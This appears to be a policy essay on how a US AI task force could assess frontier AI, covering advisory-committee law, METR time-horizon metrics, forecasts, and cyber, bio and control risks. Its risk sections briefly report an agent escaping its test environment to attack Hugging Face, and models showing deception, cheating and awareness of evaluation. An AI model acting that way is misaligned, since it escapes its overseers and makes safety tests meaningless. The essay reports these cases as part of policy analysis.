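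The way Solomon divided the work supports her case better than the headcount does. CityNews lists eight companies with a representative, including the AI developer Cohere, the Royal Bank of Canada and the venture capital firm Inovia. Their representatives would fill less than a third of the seats. The panel also had people from a public sector union, the First Nations Technology Council and a safety organisation that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched. But five of the seven academics on CityNews' list work in computer science, engineering or management. Most of the people listed, whoever their employer is, build AI or study how to build and manage things.

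Solomon's spokesperson replied that the members came from across the country and from different sectors. A better defence is that industry has the expertise. Canada ranks second in the world for top-tier AI researchers but came 20th among the OECD's mostly rich countries for AI adoption in 2023, according to a C.D. Howe Institute paper cited by CityNews. If the country's weakness is putting AI to use, people at a bank that has done so know more about the obstacles than most professors do.

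That defence works only for the questions about adoption. A bank executive has no special insight into what happens to clerks replaced by AI, but a labour economist might. Blit, who supported the government's approach, also thought the membership was weighted towards industry and asked who would make sure that every Canadian benefits.

A panel can call companies' engineers as witnesses to get their knowledge without giving the companies a vote. Members can then discuss the testimony without the witness present. But witnesses answer only the questions that members know enough to ask, whereas an engineer on the panel can correct a colleague's mistake as soon as it comes up. Testimony is the better arrangement when some members are strong independent researchers. It is riskier for a group led by lawyers and former executives, like the Force, unless PCAST's scientists help prepare the questions.

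### Open meetings and open records

In the United States the choice of members also determines how openly a panel must work. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) breaks the definition in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) into four parts:

- The body is a committee, commission, task force or similar group.
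- A statute, the President or an agency established it, or the President or an agency uses it.
- Its purpose is to provide advice or recommendations to the President, an agency or a federal officer.
- It does not consist wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

A group that meets all four must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and open them to the public. It must also make its papers available for inspection without waiting for a request. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, though courts have rarely enforced that rule, partly because the act does not define that balance.

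NSCAI operated in its first year as if these rules did not apply to it. It held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public and none announced in the Federal Register. EPIC asked for its records and for notice of its meetings, got neither, and sued on 27 September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that NSCAI had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records that an agency already holds. On 1 June 2020, he ruled that it also had to comply with FACA.

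One of the government's two main arguments against the second ruling was that NSCAI was an agency and so could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden answered that it was an agency only under FOIA's broad definition. It could not make binding decisions, and such a body could also be an advisory committee.

The lawyers also said that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees of the government, which would have exempted NSCAI from FACA. McFadden found that they were neither permanent nor part-time, because Congress had appointed them for the life of a temporary body and they worked intermittently around their regular jobs. He added that in the statute that created NSCAI, Congress had expressly exempted another new commission, on cybersecurity, from FACA but had not exempted NSCAI.

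EPIC's victory came late. NSCAI scheduled its first public plenary for 20 July 2020 (EPIC, 2020), 16 months after its first closed one, and approved its final report the following March. The FACA ruling came 248 days after the lawsuit was filed, more than twice the Force's whole schedule. McFadden had earlier refused to order faster release of the records during the case because EPIC had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Similarly, a judge ruled in September 2025 that FACA applied to the Climate Working Group, but the Energy Department had already published the group's report in July. People who want a short inquiry to work in the open need to have its charter require this, because a court will probably not help them in time.

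Whether Rice and Sacks bring the Force under FACA probably depends on a test that the federal appeals court in Washington set in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The court held that outsiders turn a group of officials into an advisory committee only if they have a vote or, where the group decides by consensus, a veto. Giving people like Rice and Sacks temporary government jobs would be a weaker defence against FACA. McFadden quoted the same court's 1993 warning that FACA would be "rather easy to avoid" if an agency could appoint private citizens to the government for two days and call them employees.

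The public may not be able to get the Force's files through FOIA either. McFadden wrote in his first ruling that the case would have been very different if NSCAI had been in the White House, because courts exempt White House units that only advise the President. The Force has a fair claim to that exemption because it reports to the President and his chief of staff, although its chair runs an agency outside the White House. Even the papers of staff on loan from other departments might be unavailable, because in another case about Cheney's group, the appeals court held that records Energy Department employees created while working for the group did not belong to the department.

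FACA does apply to PCAST, so the panel must generally deliberate in public on the part of the inquiry the Force has given it.

Some meetings should be closed, because a company will not describe an unrepaired weakness in its systems in front of reporters, and officials are more candid about another department's failures in private. FACA lets a committee close sessions that deal with classified or commercially confidential matters, and FOIA's exemptions also cover its papers. The Force could follow the same rules voluntarily. It could publish its agendas, its list of witnesses and most submissions without revealing anything an attacker could use.

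### Subpoenas, clearances and money

McFadden found no sign that NSCAI had the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. He contrasted NSCAI with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress authorized to hold hearings, compel testimony and demand documents.

Without subpoena power, a panel depends on what companies choose to tell it. This did little harm to an inquiry into how the Pentagon could make better use of AI, since companies were eager to explain what they could offer. It does more harm to an inquiry into accidents, where the most useful documents are often those a company least wants to release. A president generally cannot give a task force subpoena power by order, because that takes a statute. Andrew Ferguson's FTC has this power, but only for its own investigations, and the law restricts how it may share what it obtains.

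Subpoena power also has drawbacks. A company that expects a subpoena will send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers, and a court fight over a single demand could outlast a 120-day inquiry. The power is most useful to a panel that has a year or more and rarely needs to use it.

Security clearances affect who can serve. An outsider may wait months for one, so a short inquiry that needs intelligence about foreign AI projects will tend to recruit former officials and defence contractors who are already cleared. That leaves fewer members inclined to question the intelligence they receive. A few cleared members could instead read the classified material and tell the others what conclusions it supports. Congress sensibly required NSCAI to publish its reports but allowed a classified annex.

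A body's budget determines whether it can produce its own evidence. NSCAI's $10 million over 22 months came to about $450,000 a month, which pays for staff, travel and consultants but not for much laboratory work. Britain gave an initial £100 million to its taskforce, which did its own testing.

Who employs the staff can matter as much as how many there are. NSCAI's commissioners had regular jobs and met in full only every other month, so the daily work fell largely to its staff. Staff on loan to an interagency task force arrive with clearances and cost nothing extra, but they later return to the departments the task force assessed and depend on them for promotion. A chair who wants frank drafts on the weakest agencies should assign those chapters to people from outside those agencies.

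## Finding out what AI systems can do

The Force has no laboratory, so it has to get its evidence from people who test or build AI models. The PCAST scientists it has asked for help will probably have to question many of the same people. These people work for governments, AI companies and non-profits, so they differ in how much they can see and in what answer they would like. The members also need some idea of what models will be able to do in a year or two, because agencies will apply the report to models that do not exist yet.

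### Government testers

Two government units, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce), test frontier models directly. They concentrate on abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking and biology, and try to break the safeguards companies build into their models. In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the two jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

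CAISI can test publicly downloadable models without asking the developer, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's cooperation. The developer decides which version to hand over, how early, and whether the testers may switch off its safeguards. Users with better tools and a year to experiment may also find abilities that testers missed in a few weeks, so a model's failure in a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

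Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that encourages companies to share models 30 days before release, also calls for classified tests that companies may use to measure their models' hacking abilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The results determine which models are "covered frontier models", the ones that companies are encouraged to share early. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can work together to find and fix software flaws. It states that none of these measures authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

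The Force's officials can probably see the classified results, which is an advantage over any outside panel, though they could publish only general conclusions. But the process measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptional at biology and mediocre at hacking could escape coverage. Companies can also decline to take the tests.

Government employees who use AI at work could tell the Force about things that testers miss. In May, the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The document also describes a new reserve of outside AI experts for national security work, and the Force could ask those experts to question the testers on its behalf.

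### Company safety reports

When a leading company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews a recent one from OpenAI. The company judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The model was also OpenAI's first release to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

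OpenAI wrote those thresholds, ran the assessment and decided what to publish. It does disclose in the card, though, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was under evaluation. This problem affects other testers too. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two, so a reassuring test result means less.

Companies' records of their own work can be more useful than their test scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished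 models to users.

Outsiders could not have collected these figures and can't easily check them. A company may also have reasons to overstate such numbers to impress investors, or to understate them to postpone safeguards it has promised to adopt at a certain level of capability.

Anthropic, for example, has promised to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

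### Independent evaluators

METR, the non-profit that the FTC is investigating, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Force will probably have about that long to gather all its evidence. The researchers interviewed staff and studied internal test scores, including those of three models stronger than any the public had seen. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

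Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a much stronger reason to keep them from competitors than from officials with security clearances. The Force could ask to see the full version, and should ask early because lawyers may take weeks to agree on terms.

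METR can get access to a company only if the company allows it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). It takes no money from the major AI companies but does accept free computing credits from them, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It also sometimes relies on their word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An evaluator that embarrassed a company might lose its access, though none of this shows that METR softens its findings.

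Evaluators can avoid that dependence by testing only public models, but they then miss the strongest ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A task force that saw only the index would get a more favorable impression of the same models.

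### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for measuring AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method as applied to an earlier set of tasks. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. It then gives a model the same tasks, with six attempts at each, and checks whether the model cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

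p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs, h the time horizon and b how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A stricter standard, such as 80% success, gives a much shorter horizon for the same model.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

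The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, they come with complete instructions, and a computer can usually score the result, while real jobs are messier. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee could be much faster. Models also fail at some tasks below their horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, yet it failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours.

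METR has tried to test a wider range of tasks. Its November update included some that call for judgment, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results fit a finding in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers.

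The data on how long people take are weak for long tasks. In the set that METR introduced in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and mostly estimated the rest, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Timing more people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The resulting uncertainty is clear in one model's estimate, which ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

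A task force can rely more on METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon is growing than on the figure of 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A plausible systematic error, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes too far, at least for the trend, in concluding from the artificial tasks and the small, unrepresentative group of human testers that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger the public.

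### How fast a finding ages

The doubling time makes it possible to estimate how far out of date a report will be. If the trend holds, the time horizon grows over a given number of months by a factor of

2^(months/3.6)

The Force's 120 days are about 3.9 months, or 1.1 doublings, which is a 2.1-fold increase. If its members had measured the best public models at 27 hours on the first day, the figure would be about 58 hours by the last day. The table shows the same calculation for longer inquiries and includes the older seven-month doubling time for comparison.

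| Time since the test | Inquiry of about that length | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | The Force | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Ten months | House task force of 2024 | 7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Thirty months | NSCAI | over 300-fold | 20-fold |

A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, hardly matters to the Force, because its factor stays between 2.0 and 2.3. Over thirty months, the same error puts the factor anywhere from about 190 to 610, so the bottom row is best treated as a sign that nobody can describe AI that far ahead by extending the trend. Taken literally, the row would put the horizon at more than four years of full-time human work, far longer than any task METR could feasibly time.

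Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double its danger or usefulness. Suppose a harmful project takes a skilled person 40 hours and can't be split up. A model whose horizon grows from one hour to two is still nearly useless for it, while one that improves from 30 hours to 60 may make it practical. The consequences of failure also matter. Someone trying to break into a network can keep rerunning a model that succeeds half the time, but a power company can't let the same model run its grid. Many valuable projects also need things that a better model doesn't supply, such as laboratory equipment, a customer's trust or a permit.

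A task force should name the model and give the test date for every capability finding. It could also ask CAISI to repeat the most important tests in the two weeks before the report goes to print.

### Forecasts of AI that automates AI research

Forecasts of AI progress depend most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If it takes hold, progress will be faster than past trends suggest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects this soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers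 in the world. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

The forecasters extended several trends to reach their forecast. If progress continues in a straight line at its recent pace, the first milestone arrives by the end of 2027. Developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027. These methods overlap because several depend on data from Anthropic. The redacted METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other source.

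The forecasts have also changed substantially within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's dates. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the forecasters now infer for November. They openly discuss why they were so wrong, but a model with such a large error after three months is not a reliable basis for forecasting the next twelve.

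Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to formally validate the result. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

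Todd predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He and most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that test scores will rise slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect sudden change in the economy.

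Sceptics think that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from internal company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If OpenAI's internal figure and the extrapolation grew equally fast, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But the paper also makes the more serious claim that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. That is evidence that AI is not about to take over research, though five months at one company is a short record, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

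The same article cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's researchers, however, concluded that extra computing power was not the cause. Progress could slow when spending does if the economists are right, but it may keep accelerating if METR is. Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence that could settle this, which is another reason for the Force to ask for it.

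### Closed briefings

Companies can show officials models that nobody outside the company has used. A task force that studied only public models would miss Anthropic's three unreleased ones, for example. A briefing may be the best available way to learn what is coming in the next six months, since a company often knows what it is about to release.

A company has more control over a private demonstration than over any other source of evidence about its systems. Its staff choose what to show and can leave out failed attempts, and the officials watching often can't tell an impressive result from a routine one. Secrecy makes a claim feel more important without making it more reliable. The public can't check the resulting conclusion, as with the government's assurance about AI companies' cryptography discoveries.

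Members could bring a CAISI tester, choose some of the tasks themselves and ask each company the same written questions, including how often the model failed. They could also ask for a right that METR negotiated with Anthropic, which is to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

### Thresholds and dates instead of one predicted year

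A task force can plan for superhuman AI researchers without settling when they will arrive, by tying its recommendations to events instead of dates. A report that names 2027 will look foolish if they come in 2030, and one that names 2035 could leave the government unprepared if they come sooner. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and argues that a good plan has to work whether progress is fast or slow.

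A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which somebody has to act. For example, the Force could recommend that the Commerce Department review its security advice to AI companies within 30 days of any developer's agents completing 80% of research tasks that take people four to eight hours. OpenAI's figure in October was 35%. The review would happen in spring if agents reach 80% by then, and the department would not spend effort on it if they stall below that level.

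Anthropic's own threshold, two years' progress in one, shows how much the wording matters. METR's best estimate of the company's overall speed-up is about two, right at the threshold. Lifland and his colleagues attribute only a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which would fall short if nothing else counts. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold. A usable threshold has to specify what counts, who measures it, and whether to act on the best estimate or wait until the whole range is above it. Waiting would avoid unnecessary action if the alarm is false, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months it could mean acting one or two doublings late.

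Thresholds can also fail without anyone noticing, if a company stops publishing the figure or models become too capable for the test to measure. To guard against this, the report could ask CAISI to publish new measurements on 1 August 2027 and every six months after that, and ask the President's staff to reconsider the related recommendations whenever CAISI misses a date or can no longer measure the ability.

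## Judging the risks

A model that can break into a network causes harm only if someone uses it against a victim or it attacks one unprompted, and the victim's defences then fail. Tests measure only the model's ability, so a task force must still judge how likely an attack is to happen and succeed, and how bad the outcome would be.

PCAST is studying cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control for the Force. The evidence is strongest on cyberattacks and weakest on control, but the worst plausible outcomes are least severe for cyberattacks and most severe for loss of control.

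*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the research on all three areas, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. It covers only evidence from before December 2025, which will be over 14 months old when the Force reports. That is long enough for some of the evidence on cyberattacks to be no longer accurate.

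### Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure

An intruder has to find a weakness, get in through it, widen their access and then steal, encrypt or shut down something valuable before anyone stops them. Few people can do all of this well. A model that can do it alone lets skilled attackers go after more targets and gives unskilled ones a chance of succeeding.

By late 2025, AI systems could carry out parts of a cyberattack. In a competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. An AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. But Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and they noted that models lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors.

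Tests soon made the point about long operations out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built that simulation, then spent five months on a harder one called Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British spy agency GCHQ, helped review the new network's security, and nobody deliberately added a way in. A model started with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems, and had to take administrative control of those in the research division.

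AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also passed in every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

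Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network.
- One of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

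Other features of the test made it harder, or at least led it to understate the models' skill. A bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but a less fair one of the danger to a well-defended company, whose security staff would have had 15 hours to notice the intruder.

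Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was about right in his assessment of what the test showed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said it did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies unaided.

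The low cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. Criminals can't simply buy a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which gives defenders some time. Haigh expects that time to run out during 2027, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and their safeguards are easier to remove.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend too. However, the test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could not say whether progress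 had sped up again.

Data on actual attacks are much less informative about AI. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and helped with 337 of them, 80 of which were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These counts don't show how many attackers used AI, or whether they would have failed without it. Bengio and colleagues warn that better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks. PCAST could ask American agencies to start recording AI's role in each incident, since nobody can reconstruct it reliably afterwards.

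Official warnings are stronger than these data alone would justify. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that AI can now find on a huge scale, rather than new methods of attack.

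Warnings also get stronger as people repeat them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises it as a warning that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months. *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark, describes it as a warning that models will be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months, with a regional power grid and air traffic control among the possible targets. Because such accounts can differ this much, a task force should work from the agencies' own text.

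The main open question is whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them first, and Bengio and colleagues consider the balance uncertain. The balance probably differs by sector. A software company can update its product the same afternoon it finds a flaw, but an energy company may depend on equipment that it can hardly update and that was not designed for the internet. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours. If PCAST found out how long American utilities and hospitals actually take, it would learn more about their risk than it would from another test of a model.

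### Biosecurity and dual-use research

To cause an outbreak deliberately, someone has to choose a pathogen, obtain or make it, produce enough of it and release it effectively. AI can supply some of the knowledge for this and may help a person who gets stuck, but it can't provide a laboratory, controlled materials or hands-on practice.

Models have acquired much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models that year with extra safeguards. The companies' tests had not shown that the models could help a novice make such a weapon, but couldn't rule it out.

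Researchers find it much harder to establish whether that knowledge would make an attack more likely. The most direct method is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it with only the internet. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. Anthropic later published one in which a model without safeguards gave substantial help. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical and often illegal, so researchers usually test harmless tasks that need similar skills. Laboratories and governments also withhold results that might help an attacker.

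Some experts think that equipment, materials and skill still stop most would-be biological attackers. Others answer that AI models increasingly teach practical knowledge once learned only in a laboratory, for instance by watching a video of an experiment and pointing out the mistake. Both could be right, because attackers differ in skill. A novice may still fail in the laboratory even with good advice, while a trained biologist with bad intentions already has the skills and would save months with a model's help. The biologist may therefore be the greater danger, although most public argument is about the novice.

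Specialised biological tools, which are models trained on genetic or protein data, pose a separate problem. Scientists have used one to design a working virus that infects bacteria, not people. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, still presents the result as a warning sign. One survey rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools were both. Another survey found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

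Restricting such tools would also hinder the researchers who use them to design vaccines and drugs. A government can instead intervene later in the process. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues think synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen, so these checks would obstruct an attacker whether the design came from an AI tool or a textbook. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, also recommends them, along with AI-assisted disease surveillance, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

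### Model control and accountability

People who argue about loss of control often mean different things by it. In the broad sense, it means that an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions and they can't readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues use a much narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. When the OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, its developers arguably lost control of it in the broad sense, but the incident came nowhere near meeting the narrower definition.

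For loss of control in the narrow sense to happen, a model would need the skill to get around security and keep itself running without help. It would also need some tendency to do so, which could come from flawed training or a badly specified task. And the people in charge would have to fail to notice in time.

The evidence on skill is growing. Zero Energy is one example, and AISI also measures more specific abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simplified tests of whether models can copy themselves onto other computers and whether they can do AI research. In February, Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, as they define the term, but that these systems were improving in relevant capabilities.

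A model's abilities are weak evidence of how it tends to behave. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy because AISI told it to. But Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international review, told Transformer in the piece *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns about how models tend to behave had been only theoretical until the past year. He said researchers had since seen early signs of deception and cheating, and of models recognising that they were being tested, which makes a problem harder to notice in time.

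Some AI safety researchers put the chance of a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, above 10% within a decade. With no past cases to draw on, they have to judge how capable AI will become, whether its aims will match its developers' and whether people could recover from a mistake. If one expert assigns twice as much risk as another on each of these three judgments, their overall estimates will differ eightfold. Estimates of 10% and 1% may therefore reflect fairly small disagreements on each judgment.

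Trump administration officials have mostly rejected such warnings or changed the subject. Bessent called them alarmist. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, acknowledged concerns about control but expects safeguards to develop along with the technology. He also argues in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries from advancing. He may be right, but the danger could be severe even if a unilateral slowdown would do nothing to reduce it.

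Researchers provide better evidence for scepticism. No incident so far has come close to a catastrophe, and one of the most worried scientists in the field chaired the review that made the February judgment about missing capabilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues accept in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI companies are moving quickly towards automated AI research, but find it less clear that this will create severe risks. This supports a low estimate of the risk for the next year. It is much less reassuring about the next ten years, because we would expect no disasters while models are too weak to cause them, whether or not later models will be dangerous.

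PCAST can't settle this dispute in a few months, but it could ask prominent people on each side to write down what they would expect to see by the end of 2027 if they were wrong. A sceptic might name a model that hides from its developers outside a test. Someone who expects catastrophe might name a much more capable generation of models that stays honest when it has no sign that anyone is watching. The next task force could then check whether any of these things had happened.

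Kupor points to existing product-liability law as a source of accountability and says that companies that doubt they can control their products should take their legal responsibilities seriously. Liability is a reasonable deterrent for harms that a company could pay for. It weakens as the possible damage grows beyond the company's value, because a bankrupt firm pays the same whether it caused $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion.

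### Ways to compare unlike risks

A risk register is the most familiar method. It lists each harm with a likelihood band, a severity band and the name of the official responsible for it. Departments can fill one in quickly, and it stops them from forgetting the less dramatic risks. The bands need definitions, because readers interpret words like "likely" differently. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the British intelligence community's standard yardstick, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, so people will be able to check its forecasts about ransomware against what happens if it makes enough of them.

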